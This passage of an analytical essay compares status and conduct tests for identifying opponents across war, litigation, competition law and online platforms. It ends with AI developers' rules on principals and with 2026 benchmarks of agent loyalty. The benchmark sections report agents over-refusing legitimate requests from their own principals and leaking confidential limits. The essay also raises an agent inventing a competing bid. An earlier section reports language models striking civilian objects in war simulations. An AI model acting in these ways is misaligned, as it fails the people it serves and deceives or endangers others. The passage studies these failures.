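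The officers said the army knew that about 10% of the people marked had been marked wrongly. Ynetnews reported that this figure came from checking a random sample, after which the army approved wide use of the system. If that rate held across the whole list of 37,000, about 3,700 people would have been marked wrongly. That error rate is far lower than that of the invented membership program, which is wrong about more than half the people it flags. But the sample may be a poor guide to the error rate of later lists if someone lowered the threshold afterwards.

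A list of this kind leaves time for checking, but Abraham's sources said the army used little of it. One officer said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the person was male.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies much of this. It told the *Guardian* that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom it may attack. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition, and that commanders must assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. Meyer (2024), in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, noted that Abraham's sources were anonymous and that *Fortune* could not verify their accounts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of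 AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise cautions that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the IDF's systems.

More testimony has appeared since then, but no independent audit. *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, September 2026) introduced a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. It reports that in many cases the intended target turned out not to be in the building. *NAZA’s allegation of a system* (Grobman, 2026) objects that the film presents part of the targeting process as the whole, because intelligence and estimates of civilian harm were inputs to decisions, not the decisions themselves. That distinction matters if analysts carried out the independent checks the army requires, but if they spent 20 seconds on each name, the input largely determined the decision.

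If the reports are accurate, several of the faults lay in how the army applied its criterion. An officer quoted by Common Dreams said that most of the mistakes happened because a militant had passed his phone to someone else. The function criterion does not permit attacking someone for using a phone that once belonged to a militant. Meyer also reports that the data used to train Lavender included some civil defence workers. A system trained on such data will flag people who resemble rescue workers as well as those who resemble fighters. Closeness to a militant group also does not establish that someone has a combat role.

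Strikes on homes could kill many civilians even if the target list had no errors, and the list's error rate would not include those deaths. Abraham's sources said that the army usually attacked the people on the list at home at night, when their families were present, because they were easier to find there. The army reportedly accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF rejects the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Even if every man on the list had a combat role, only the function criterion would permit these attacks, and then only if they were proportionate.

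A lower error rate can also come with more wrongful attacks if an army carries out more strikes. Ben Daniel (2026), a severe critic of the war, points out in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that the Israeli army attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. If an army halves its error rate but carries out three times as many strikes, it makes 50% more wrongful attacks. Software that finds targets quickly can therefore make a war more dangerous for civilians even if it makes each strike more accurate.

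### Language models in simulated wars

Armies are also considering language models, the technology behind chatbots, as planning aids. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested three of them in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. The models acted on behalf of nations and chose military actions over a series of turns. Drinkall recorded how often they attacked civilian objects and gave each strike a value for the civilian casualties it implied.

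OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 all attacked civilian objects in simulations, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

These results favour neither criterion. The models chose among objects rather than people, and an attack on a civilian object is unlawful whether the attacker judges people by status or by conduct. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. The differences between models do suggest that the choice of software can matter a great deal even under the same rule.

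The rise over time matters for the 20-day calculation, which assumed that the conduct detector's operators would be as careful on the last day as on the first. If they grow more tolerant of harm during a long conflict and start acting on weaker evidence, the conduct criterion will lose its advantage sooner.

### The boat strikes

Since September 2025, the US military has been attacking boats it says are smuggling drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026) reports that the campaign had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels by 1 December 2026. *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reports continuing doubts about whether the campaign is legal, after a strike on 30 November killed six people.

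CBS News' *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean* (2026) notes that the Trump administration calls its targets "narcoterrorists". In a notice to Congress in October 2025, the administration asserted that the United States was in a non-international armed conflict with drug cartels it had designated as terrorist organisations, and it described suspected smugglers as unlawful combatants. According to press reports, government lawyers also argued that the drugs are a legitimate target because their sale pays for the cartels' violence. The argument has some force if one accepts its premises. Drugs kill many Americans, some cartels are heavily armed and well organised, and in an armed conflict a state does not have to wait for an enemy fighter to attack first.

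Critics reject the premises. *Who Counts as a Combatant*, a legal explainer on Military.com, does not discuss the boat strikes by name, but it states the general objection. Calling someone a terrorist or a narco-trafficker does not change his legal status. Drug trafficking counts as direct participation in hostilities only if it is closely linked to the fighting in an armed conflict, which requires intense violence between organised parties.

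Even if there were an armed conflict, a typical cocaine smuggler would have difficulty meeting either the conduct criterion or the function criterion. The cocaine harms people only after others have sold it and buyers have chosen to take it, so his delivery does not cause the harm in one step. He usually wants to make money, not to help one side defeat another. Smuggling every week does not make it a combat function, and the same is true of most weapons smugglers for a rebel group. The American military's test of membership is looser, but it still requires him to belong to an armed group that is a party to a conflict.

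Better intelligence would not resolve this dispute, because the administration and its critics disagree about whom the criterion covers. If every person killed had been smuggling cocaine, the administration could say that it had made no mistakes, while its critics could say that all 249 deaths were wrongful.

The facts are also hard to establish. The US Coast Guard stops suspected smuggling boats too, and the crew of one cutter, the *James*, carried out nine interdictions in the eastern Pacific in 2025. Officers who board a boat can check whether it is carrying drugs, and a court can hear the suspects' account. A strike usually destroys the cargo and kills the people who could have explained what they were doing, so outsiders are unlikely to find out how often the military hit the wrong boat.

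## How lawsuits, markets and online platforms identify an opponent

Contests in court, in markets and on online platforms clearly have sides. A lawsuit begins with a list of names, a baker knows which other bakers are after her customers, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps a list of people and groups it bans. But these contests may have nothing like membership in an army, in which case only conduct could make someone an opponent. The best reason to think so is that an army exists to fight, and its members train for that and take orders, while a company exists to do other work, such as running warehouses or selling printers, and most of its staff couldn't name the people it is suing.

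Courts, markets and platforms all use some form of membership to identify opponents, but it is nearly always narrower than working for the other side. Membership mainly determines who is part of the contest and therefore has to accept ordinary moves against them. For harsher steps, courts usually require evidence of what the person did. Meta's list is the main exception.

### Parties to a lawsuit

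A person becomes a defendant when a plaintiff files a complaint that names him, whether or not he has done anything wrong. He must then respond by a deadline or risk losing by default. In American federal courts, the plaintiff can also send him written questions, which only parties have to answer. To get documents from an unwilling outsider, a lawyer needs a subpoena and must take reasonable steps not to burden the recipient unduly. Being a party is therefore a status, much as being a soldier is. It exposes a person to what the opposing side may ordinarily do, regardless of who is in the right, and anyone can check the court file to see who the parties are.

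A defendant becomes a party to a lawsuit because his opponent names him, unlike a soldier, whose own state puts him in uniform. Anyone who can pay the filing fee can sue a stranger, and plaintiffs sometimes sue the wrong company. The status is tolerable because the defendant can ask a judge to dismiss the claim. The judge can also penalise a lawyer who filed it without any basis. If the case goes ahead, the judgment depends on conduct, since being the defendant is not in itself a ground for damages.

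### Which employees count as the company

When a company is a party to a lawsuit, the other side's lawyers must determine which of its employees they may contact. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of professional conduct, which states adapt into binding rules. Under Model Rule 4.2, a lawyer who knows that someone has a lawyer in a matter may not discuss the matter with that person unless the other lawyer consents or the law or a court order allows it. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.2 Communication with Person Represented by Counsel* quotes the ABA's concerns that opposing lawyers might take advantage of the person, interfere with her relationship with her own lawyer, or get her to reveal information without legal advice.

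Comment 7 applies the rule to organisations. As the Missouri Bar quotes it from its own state's version, it puts three groups of employees off limits:

- those who supervise, direct or regularly consult the organisation's lawyer about the matter
- those who have authority to commit the organisation in the matter, for example by agreeing to a settlement
- those whose acts or omissions in the matter may count as the organisation's own when a court decides whether it is liable

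A lawyer may phone anyone else at the company without asking.

The New York case *Niesig v. Team I* (1990) shows why the list is short. A construction worker who had fallen from scaffolding sued the site's owner and the general contractor, who brought the worker's employer into the case. The worker's lawyer wanted to talk privately to the employer's other workers who had been on the site. A lower court barred private interviews with all current employees. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, thought this went too far, because informal interviews are an inexpensive way to find out what happened and a company should not be able to block access to every witness it employs. It also rejected a test that would have protected only senior managers. The court barred contact with employees whose acts in the matter bind the company or count as its own, and with those who carry out its lawyers'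 advice, but it allowed interviews with workers who had only seen the accident.

The lower court reasonably worried that one unguarded conversation with an employee can lose a company its case. The ABA gave this worry more weight until 2002, when it dropped wording that also covered anyone whose statement might count as an admission by the organisation (the older comment is reproduced in *II. Applicable Ethics Rules*). That wording could cover nearly everyone who knew anything useful, because under the federal rules of evidence, an employee's statements about her own work can often be used against her employer.

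This protection ends when an employee leaves the company. In a 2007 case between the brokerage firm Muriel Siebert and the software company Intuit, the New York Court of Appeals allowed Intuit's lawyers to interview a former Siebert executive, noting that *Niesig* covers only certain current employees. Under the D.C. Bar's version of the rule, lawyers still may not seek legally protected information from former employees. They may also contact a company's in-house lawyers directly, since the rule mainly protects people with no legal training.

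This way of sorting employees resembles the function criterion. A manager who directs the company's lawyers or can settle the case has a lasting role in the dispute, like someone with a continuous combat function in a war. A driver whose forklift hit the plaintiff, however, belongs to the third group because of a single act. Her protection lasts as long as she keeps the job and the case continues, whereas a civilian's protection comes and goes under the revolving door.

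A person's role also has the opposite effect from the one it has in war. A rebel commander's role exposes him to attack, while a manager's role protects her from a private call from the other side's lawyer, who may be free to call the payroll clerk. The protection belongs largely to the company, and an employee can't waive it by agreeing to talk. The protection is also limited, since the other side can still require the manager to answer questions under oath with the company's lawyer beside her. Because being on a side can protect a person from one measure and expose her to another, one has to know both that the engineer belongs to the warehouse company and what someone proposes to do to her.

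Suppose the warehouse company sued over the sensors. The sensor maker's lawyer could phone the university lecturer, and probably the payroll clerk. If the engineer had only read the thermometers, she would resemble the workers who saw the fall in *Niesig*, and the lawyer could probably phone her too. If the sensor maker countersued over her post and argued that the company was liable for it, the lawyer could not phone her. The rule's main practical weakness is that a lawyer may have to make this judgement before anyone has settled what the claims are. The lawyer could lose a witness by being too cautious, or be removed from the case for phoning someone the rule protects.

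### Five lost lawsuits in seven years

Suing the same neighbour every few months can ruin him even if he always wins. California courts can restrict people who do this. According to the San Joaquin County Superior Court's *Vexatious Litigants*, a person qualifies as a vexatious litigant if, within the previous seven years and without a lawyer, he pursued at least five lawsuits, not counting small claims, that he lost or left pending for two years or more without good reason. A person also qualifies if he repeatedly tries, without a lawyer, to reopen a case against the same defendant after a final judgment against him.

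The five-suit test is a conduct criterion with a number and a time limit, which the ICRC's tests lack. A clerk with access to the records can apply it without deciding whether a litigant is malicious, and the litigant can work out in advance where he stands. But a fixed number also produces arbitrary results. The Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, explains that four lost suits are not enough, and neither are five if one falls outside the seven years or if a lawyer handled one of them. A rich man who pays lawyers to harass his former business partner will therefore never reach the count, while a poor woman who honestly believed in five weak claims and couldn't afford a lawyer to advise her against them will reach it.

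The legislature has partly dealt with the first problem by adding tests that don't require a set number of lawsuits. Since 2022, for example, one meritless lawsuit can be enough if it harasses or intimidates a defendant who is protected from the plaintiff by a domestic violence restraining order.

Under California law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes § 391.7*, a judge who finds that someone is a vexatious litigant may issue a prefiling order. The litigant then needs a presiding judge's permission to file any new lawsuit without a lawyer. The order covers suits against anyone, including people the litigant has never sued before, and it doesn't expire when the old lawsuits become more than seven years old. To have it lifted, the litigant must apply to the court and show that the facts have changed. The rule therefore uses conduct to assign something like a status. It also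 uses past acts to predict future ones, which the ICRC refuses to allow for civilians who have fought repeatedly.

That is easier to accept here than in war, because a wrongly labelled litigant loses much less than a wrongly labelled farmer. A judge makes the finding, and the litigant can contest it and can still bring a good claim with permission or through a lawyer. In *Shalant v. Girardi* (2011), the California Supreme Court allowed a man under such an order to continue alone after the lawyer who had filed his suit left the case. The statute restricted only filing, which leaves an obvious gap.

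### Taking a rival's customer

Business rivals treat each other in ways that would look hostile anywhere else. A baker who persuades a café to stop buying from another baker deliberately costs that baker money. American law has a tort, or civil wrong, for deliberate interference with other people's business relations, and courts would have to forbid competition if they applied it literally. *Application of Antitrust Principles to Business Tort Claims* describes how courts avoid this by treating competition as a defence. Many courts rely on section 768 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers.

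Section 768 first applies a status test: the person who loses the business must be the actor's competitor. It also sets four further conditions and covers only deals the customer has not yet made or contracts the customer may end at will. If a café has signed a contract for a year's bread, a rival baker is not allowed to persuade it to break that contract.

The deal must concern something the baker and her rival are competing over. She may go after the café's order, but section 768 does not protect her if she persuades her rival's bank to refuse him a mortgage on his house. She must also avoid wrongful means. Her action must not create or continue an unlawful restraint of trade, which it might do if she secretly agreed with all the other bakers in town to deprive him of customers. Her purpose must be at least partly to advance her own interest in competing. She may dislike her rival and enjoy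 watching him lose, as long as she also wants the order.

All of these conditions must hold, as with the ICRC's three tests, but the purpose test excludes only people whose reasons don't include competition. The outcome therefore depends mostly on the restriction on means, and a 1980 case about a pump shows how much that restriction leaves open.

In *M & M Rental Tools, Inc. v. Milchem, Inc.*, Wood (1980) ruled for Theodore Briggs, who had left M & M for a competitor, and for his new employer. Briggs was visiting his old workplace in New Mexico when someone called to rent a pump for an oil company. The manager was out, and while a former colleague was about to radio him, Briggs asked for the phone, said that he had a pump, and got the rental. Judge Wood did not apply section 768 itself, but considered the rivalry in judging whether Briggs's motive or means were improper. Briggs had wanted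 to rent out a pump, so his purpose was not solely to harm M & M. Wood also cited a list of improper means that included violence, threats, deceit, bribery, baseless lawsuits and defamation, but not taking a customer while visiting a competitor. One of the three judges dissented because he thought Briggs had taken advantage of the manager's absence to steal a deal from M & M.

The majority was probably right, since a law against bad manners would lead to too many lawsuits. But the restriction on means can also allow conduct that many people would call dishonest. In 1995, the sports agency ProServ promised the baseball catcher Ivan Rodriguez between $2 million and $4 million in endorsements, according to LexPlug's *Speakers of Sport, Inc. v. ProServ, Inc*. Rodriguez ended his contract with his old agency, which he could do at will, but the endorsements never came. Posner (1999), in *Speakers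 of Sport Inc v. Proserv Inc*, ruled against the old agency because a competitor may persuade a customer to end such a contract, and because under Illinois law a single false promise was not actionable fraud unless it was part of a larger scheme.

A firm can also mistake the misuse of its client list for ordinary competition. In the Supreme Court of Ohio's *Fred Siegel Co., L.P.A. v. Arter & Hadden* (1999), a lawyer had moved to another firm and written to clients of her old one. The court accepted that section 768 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts could protect her, but an unpublished list of names and addresses can be a trade secret. The old firm can't tell from such a letter alone whether the competitor is using a stolen list.

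Companies also keep lists of opponents. When Toyota launched its Lexus cars in America, it didn't want traders to buy them there and resell them in Japan. It gave its dealers a list of suspected "offenders" and warned them against doing business with anyone on it. John Della Penna, a car wholesaler, lost his supply and sued. In *Della Penna v. Toyota* (1995), the California Supreme Court ruled for Toyota, holding that a plaintiff like him must prove an act that was wrongful in some way beyond the interference with his business. Justice Arabian's opinion left "wrongful" largely undefined and gave traders listed by mistake no general right to a hearing. They could look for other suppliers, but that would help less if one company controlled the supply.

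The American Law Institute has since moved further from status. A 2018 draft of its third *Restatement*, published in The ALI Adviser, replaced the old question of whether interference was "improper" with a definition of wrongful conduct. For existing contracts, this meant acting to take the contract's benefits for oneself, committing a separate, intentional legal wrong, or acting solely to injure the plaintiff. For deals not yet made, the final version requires a separate legal wrong whoever the defendant is, so a competitor hardly needs a special defence. Hill and Cetrino say the finished *Restatement*, released in 2020, revolutionises this area of law, but the drafters said they did not intend to change many results. The pump case suggests that few results would change because judges were already looking mainly at the means.

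The move away from status also suits the engineer better. She isn't the sensor maker's competitor, so section 768 of the second *Restatement* wouldn't protect her if her post drove away the two other buyers. But section 772 protects anyone who interferes by giving truthful information. If the sensors do drift at low temperatures, her post is truthful and section 772 protects her, just as it would protect the lecturer.

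### Lexmark and the maker of the chips

Competition law also must decide who may treat a dishonest advertiser as a legal opponent. The Lanham Act, the main American statute on trademarks and false advertising, allows suits by "any person" who believes that the advertising is likely to damage him. Courts do not read this literally, but until 2014 federal appeals courts disagreed about how to narrow it, and three of them let only actual competitors sue.

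That status rule had an awkward result in a dispute between the printer company Lexmark and Static Control. Lexmark sold discounted toner cartridges to customers who agreed to return them when empty, and fitted each cartridge with a microchip that disabled it once the toner ran out. Other businesses refilled used cartridges and sold them more cheaply. Static Control made a chip that let those businesses get around Lexmark's, but it did not refill cartridges itself. It alleged that Lexmark had written to most of the refilling companies, falsely telling them that using Static Control's products was illegal. If so, Lexmark had attacked Static Control's business directly, even though the two companies did not compete to sell cartridges.

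In *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.* (2014), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court that a plaintiff does not have to compete with the advertiser to sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act. The plaintiff must instead have suffered an injury to a commercial interest in reputation or sales, which the act protects, and the false advertising must be closely enough connected to that injury to be its proximate cause. Ordinarily this requires that the advertising deceived customers and led them to take their business away from the plaintiff.

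Scalia illustrated the second test with a company driven out of business by false advertising. The company can sue, but its landlord and electricity supplier cannot, because they lost money only when the company stopped paying them. In his contrasting example, a carmaker that falsely claims a rival's airbags are defective injures both the rival and the rival's airbag supplier, even if it was aiming only at the rival.

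This resembles the ICRC's test of direct causation, including Schmitt's difficulty in counting causal steps. Static Control also argued that it lost sales whenever the refilling companies did. A strict rule would have excluded that harm because it was indirect. But the chips had no other use and each refilled cartridge needed one, so 10,000 fewer refilled cartridges would mean about 10,000 fewer chips sold. The court accepted the extra step because the second loss followed almost automatically from the first. The ICRC's integral-part rule makes a similar allowance. In both fields, the number of steps seems to matter less than whether something else could have intervened.

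The court also rejected a test in which judges weighed five factors, such as how remote the plaintiff was and how speculative the damages were. It said that open-ended balancing can produce unpredictable and sometimes arbitrary results, and that a requirement is not something to weigh against other considerations. The same criticism applies to the American military's list of considerations for direct participation in hostilities.

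The old rule was easier to apply, but it excluded possible victims like Static Control. Under the new tests, Static Control won the chance to prove its allegations, though a company that competes with the advertiser will still usually find it easier to prove its case. The new tests also leave some injured people out. Neither a consumer who buys a bad product because of a false advertisement nor a business misled by a supplier can sue under the Lanham Act. If the sensor maker's advertising is false, a rival that lost orders could sue under the Act, but the warehouse company that bought the sensors would have to rely on its contract or on other laws.

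### Lists and behaviour on Facebook

Online platforms have to identify opponents among billions of accounts, and they know most of these only by what the accounts do. François (2019), in *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, divided the problem into three parts that companies and regulators still find useful. They can look for manipulative actors (such as a foreign intelligence service), deceptive behaviour (such as a few people using hundreds of fake accounts to seem like a crowd), or harmful content (such as false cures for cancer). François noted that the American public had worried mostly about actors, companies had concentrated on behaviour, and governments had worried most about content. Pamment, in *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework*, later added the degree and effect of a campaign.

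Looking for actors is closest to using a status criterion, and looking for behaviour is closest to using a conduct criterion. Looking for content is harder to classify because, although posting a lie is an act, a rule against the content also applies to anyone who later shares it in good faith.

These three things also become visible at different times. In September 2014, Twitter accounts spread news of a chemical disaster in Louisiana. Officials soon found that the disaster was invented, and it later emerged that the accounts had worked together to create the impression of a local panic. Platforms and the American government confirmed only years afterwards that the accounts belonged to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts. A platform that had waited to learn who was behind them would have acted too late, which is a strong practical argument for judging behaviour.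 A soldier faces almost the opposite situation, because an enemy's uniform is visible at once and his acts may not be.

Meta uses both criteria. Under its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, it removes networks of accounts, pages and groups that the same people control and use to deceive Meta or its users, or to evade its other rules. It applies the policy whatever the accounts' content or ideology, so a network that promotes a candidate is treated the same as one that attacks him. François reports that when Meta took down 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019, it said it was acting because the operators had used fake accounts to misrepresent themselves, not because of what they had posted.

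The policy depends on status as well as conduct. Meta classes an operation as foreign interference if its operators are in a different country from their audience. Another rule applies only to governments that have blocked social media for a sustained period. They may not use their official accounts to deny the use of force in an attack on another state's territory.

The main known gap in the usual rule against fake accounts is that people can cause harm together under their real names. The Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021) describes one such case. Querdenken, a German movement that opposed pandemic restrictions, used networks that did not break the rule, so Facebook created a new one and removed much of the network the same day. This closed the gap but brought Facebook nearer to judging people by the movement they belonged to. Such rules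 can also wrongly catch people who coordinate honestly. François includes among those affected good-faith users who have engaged in deceptive behaviour by mistake, and asks how platforms will notify them and whether they can appeal. The number of these users is hard to know because the platforms hold nearly all the evidence.

Under its *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy, Meta designates groups and people as dangerous and bans them, whatever a particular account has posted. Users break the rules if they create a page on behalf of a designated group, even if everything on it is harmless, or if they say they are members. The policy has two tiers. The first includes terrorist groups, hate groups and large criminal organisations. The second includes armed groups that fight soldiers but do not deliberately target civilians, and groups that are preparing or encouraging violence but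 may not yet have committed any.

Designation is a status, but Meta bases it on behaviour, above all on ties to violence. Ohlin wanted membership in an armed group to work in a similar way, as a label that summarises conduct over a longer period. The best argument for designation is that banned groups come back. If Meta judged each account only by its own behaviour, a terrorist group could keep opening new accounts and use each one until it posted something forbidden. Meta's *Our Approach To Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* describes removing a whole network of banned accounts at once, and cites a 2023 paper by two Meta researchers that found the tactic effective against hate groups.

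The policy goes wrong more often with people who belong to no designated group. Ordinary users may report on designated groups, discuss them neutrally or condemn them, but Meta removes the post by default if their intention is unclear. The ICRC, by contrast, presumes in cases of doubt that a person is protected from attack. Deleting a post is far less serious than killing someone, and Meta can restore the post later, but a default that would be tolerable for one post can silence a great many people when applied to billions. The Intercept (2023) obtained internal documents in which Meta admitted that it had removed more speech under the policy than it intended, and reported that the company was changing its rules to remove less.

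Mistakes on the list itself are harder to detect, because Meta doesn't publish it. The company says that publication would create security and legal risks and help dangerous groups evade its controls. The Intercept obtained an earlier copy that sorted its entries into hate, crime, terrorism, militarised social movements and violent non-state actors. The full list has thousands of names, including musical acts. A listed musician may learn of the listing only when fans' posts disappear, whereas a soldier knows his own status and a defendant receives the complaint.

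Leaving Meta's list is also difficult. Since January 2024, Meta has been willing to remove a group or person no longer involved in violence or hate, provided they are not on certain American government lists and do not remain a symbol of violence or hate or serve to incite more of it. A former militant who has done nothing violent for twenty years can therefore stay banned because a government list is out of date or because other people still treat him as a symbol of violence, neither of which would matter under a conduct criterion.

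### The owner of a hijacked computer

Judging by behaviour can also identify the wrong person when the behaviour is a machine's. A botnet is a network of devices that an attacker has secretly taken over, usually with malicious software. The attacker can instruct thousands of them to flood a website with requests until it stops working. The website's operator sees the devices' addresses but not the attacker's. In 2016, software called Mirai took over home cameras and routers, many of which still had their factory passwords. Most of the owners had bought a cheap camera and forgotten about it. That October, an attack using such devices made Twitter, Netflix and other sites hard to reach for many people.

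A careless status criterion would treat each owner as an attacker because her camera belongs to the botnet, and a careless conduct criterion would do the same because the hostile traffic comes from her house. The second mistake is more tempting because the evidence is accurate. But the owner, like the driver with a hidden bomb in his van, neither chose the attack nor knew about it, and she had no control over what the camera sent. The attacker is the person who gave the instruction. American prosecutors eventually convicted three men for creating Mirai and did not pursue the cameras' owners.

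Meta's rule on inauthentic behaviour makes a similar distinction. It defines a network by who controls it, so if a network's operators have taken over a genuine group, Meta may remove them and let the uninvolved members stay. The same approach suits a stolen account that starts advertising fraudulent investments. The platform can lock the account to stop the fraud and return it once the owner proves her identity, instead of banning her as a fraudster when she was the first victim.

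The website's operator can block the traffic from the camera before anyone finds the culprit, because he is responding to what the device is doing and isn't accusing anyone. He would need much better grounds to report the owner as a criminal. He may not break into her network to disable the camera, which would probably be a crime in the United States even if he did it to defend his site. If her internet provider has warned her twice and she has left the camera running, she is careless and may bear some responsibility for the next attack, even though she didn't launch it.

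Blocking one infected camera may also shut out an entire neighbourhood, because some internet providers give hundreds of customers the same public address. An operator can limit the damage by blocking only the kind of request the camera is sending, and by lifting the block when the flood of requests stops.

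## What AI developers instruct and how AI agents behave

The operator who blocks a hijacked camera decides for himself how far to go. If a company lets an AI agent make such decisions, the response depends on how the developer trained the agent to treat outsiders and whether the training worked.

### Anthropic's rules on roles

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026 and uses it to train its general-access models. In it, Anthropic recognises three types of principal: the company itself, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users who talk to it. Which type someone is depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity they are. An Anthropic employee who writes the instructions for an app is an operator, and a developer who uses her own app is both operator and user.

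Everyone else in the conversation is a non-principal. If Claude translates for a tourist talking to a shopkeeper, only the tourist is its principal. If it negotiates against another AI agent, that agent is a non-principal even if it is another copy of Claude. Documents, emails and search results are not principals either, and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information rather than commands. If the engineer's forum post included an instruction for AI agents to cut their prices, the sensor maker's agent should note the instruction without obeying it.

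A role in a conversation is a kind of status, and an agent can usually identify each person's role without judging their character. But roles determine only whom Claude serves and whose instructions count, and Anthropic wants Claude to still care about everyone else's wellbeing. Principals, the people whose instructions count, can lose trust through their conduct. An operator who asks for clearly harmful behaviour gets less benefit of the doubt, and Claude may become more cautious about related tasks it would otherwise have helped with.

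Anthropic says Claude should be courteous to other AI agents as long as they are courteous too, and may treat them "with suspicion if it becomes clear they are being adversarial" or have ill intent. This criterion is based on conduct. An agent that bargains hard against Claude for a warehouse company can't be adversarial in this sense merely because of whom it represents, since then every agent on the other side would be, and the condition wouldn't distinguish between them. "Ill intent" is harder to apply. Claude has a written record and more time to judge intent than a soldier in battle, but a polite message can still be a trick. The condition also sets no time limit on suspicion, so it is unclear whether Claude should trust an agent again if it tries one trick and then behaves well.

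The condition lets a suspicious agent check the other side's figures, ask for documents, or share less information. It doesn't permit the agent to harm the other side, such as by lying to the other agent or having that agent's owner thrown off a platform. A vague trigger is tolerable because mistaken suspicion leads to a few extra checks, whereas a mistaken accusation could get the engineer fired. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to fixed rules, but it accepts that rules make more sense where errors are serious enough for predictability to become critical, which seems to be true of public accusations against outsiders.

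### OpenAI's rules and the law of agency

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, rank instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default, which has much the same effect as Anthropic's rule on non-principals. The two companies differ more on honesty. OpenAI's main rule is that the assistant should not mislead users, while Anthropic explicitly extends honesty to the other party in a negotiation.

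The law has dealt with human agents for much longer. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) sets out what an agent owes her principal, including loyalty, confidentiality and staying within her authority. She owes no such loyalty to the other party, but she still owes them the ordinary duties everyone owes everyone else, and her principal's orders don't excuse her from those. If she defrauds or defames the other party, she is liable, and her principal may be as well. The other party may also have a claim against her if she claims an authority she doesn't have. Nobody can sue software, so someone injured by an AI agent would have to sue the people or companies behind it.

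A counterparty therefore isn't entitled to the agent's help but is entitled not to be defrauded. In practice, the line between fraud and ordinary bargaining is a little blurred. The American Bar Association's rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to others, but under a comment to the rules, estimates of value and remarks about what a client would settle for ordinarily don't count as such statements. A negotiator can get away with falsely saying that her client would never accept less than $40 a sensor. Inventing a bid from another buyer is much harder to defend, because whether someone made a bid is a matter of fact.

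### Loyalty to the principal

Several benchmarks from 2026 test how well AI agents represent someone. In PrincipalBench, which Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, introduced, an agent receives a private briefing and then talks to a counterparty who tries to get more out of it than it should give. The seller of a used car, for example, is asking $15,000 but would accept $12,000, and does not want the buyer to know. An agent fails if it names the lower figure, gives in to an ultimatum, or lets slip that she is eager to sell. (Li works for Pine AI, a company whose agent handles phone disputes for its customers.)

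The benchmark has 75 items. Li and Shi ran 13 models on a core of 36 under three sets of instructions. Nine models had harm rates below 20%, three had rates from 53.6% to 75.3%, and one fell in between. Nearly all of the failures in the high-harm group came from refusing legitimate requests. On the core items, these three models failed to do something they should have done in 67% of runs but leaked a secret in only 3%, compared with 14% and 12% for the low-harm group. The split was present even without special instructions about loyalty, and it didn't match the models' developers, since each group included one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

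In a typical over-refusal, an agent won't summarise its principal's own notes for her because it thinks they are secret. It treats her as it should treat a prying buyer. An agent that suspects everyone has failed at the easier task of recognising whom it represents, although its behaviour can look cautious, especially in a safety test that counts only leaks.

In this benchmark, "harm" means failing the principal. One of its six categories also concerns outsiders, because an agent can fail by revealing the names of other witnesses to an incident. But an agent that invented a second buyer to keep the price up would commit none of the six failures. A low harm rate is therefore good evidence that an agent is loyal to its principal, but almost no evidence of how it treats the person it is bargaining with.

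Li and Shi also tried to improve the models by giving them a prompt with seven rules of loyalty and by training smaller models further. With both methods, fewer leaks meant more refusals. Li and Shi suspect that this tradeoff reflects a structural limit. They may be right, but they tried only a few methods, and another might work better.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) bases SovereignNegotiation-Bench on the duties of human agents. The benchmark has 252 situations, such as a disputed refund or the sale of a bicycle, each in seven versions with a different counterparty tactic. A fixed program plays the counterparty. If the agent reveals the worst deal its principal would accept, the program offers that deal and doesn't change its offer. When a simple rule-based agent revealed this limit in a single sentence, it lost the entire gain from negotiating.

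Liu tested 17 open-weight models. They reached the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality in 6% to 75% of episodes, depending on the model, compared with 92% for the rule-based agent when it kept quiet. Of the 13,755 agreements the models made, 48% involved at least one breach. The models were much better at respecting their principal's limit than at keeping it secret. One model disclosed the limit in 80% of episodes but accepted a deal beyond it in only 3%.

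Liu also lists a duty of candour, which an agent owes to both its principal and the counterparty. Most models were fairly candid with the principal. All but one asked her to approve an amount that the counterparty had not offered in at most 7% of episodes, and the remaining model did so in 27%. Liu designed a check for false claims to the counterparty, using a language model as the judge, but did not include it in the results. This benchmark therefore also leaves open whether an agent that is faithful to its principal is honest with the counterparty.

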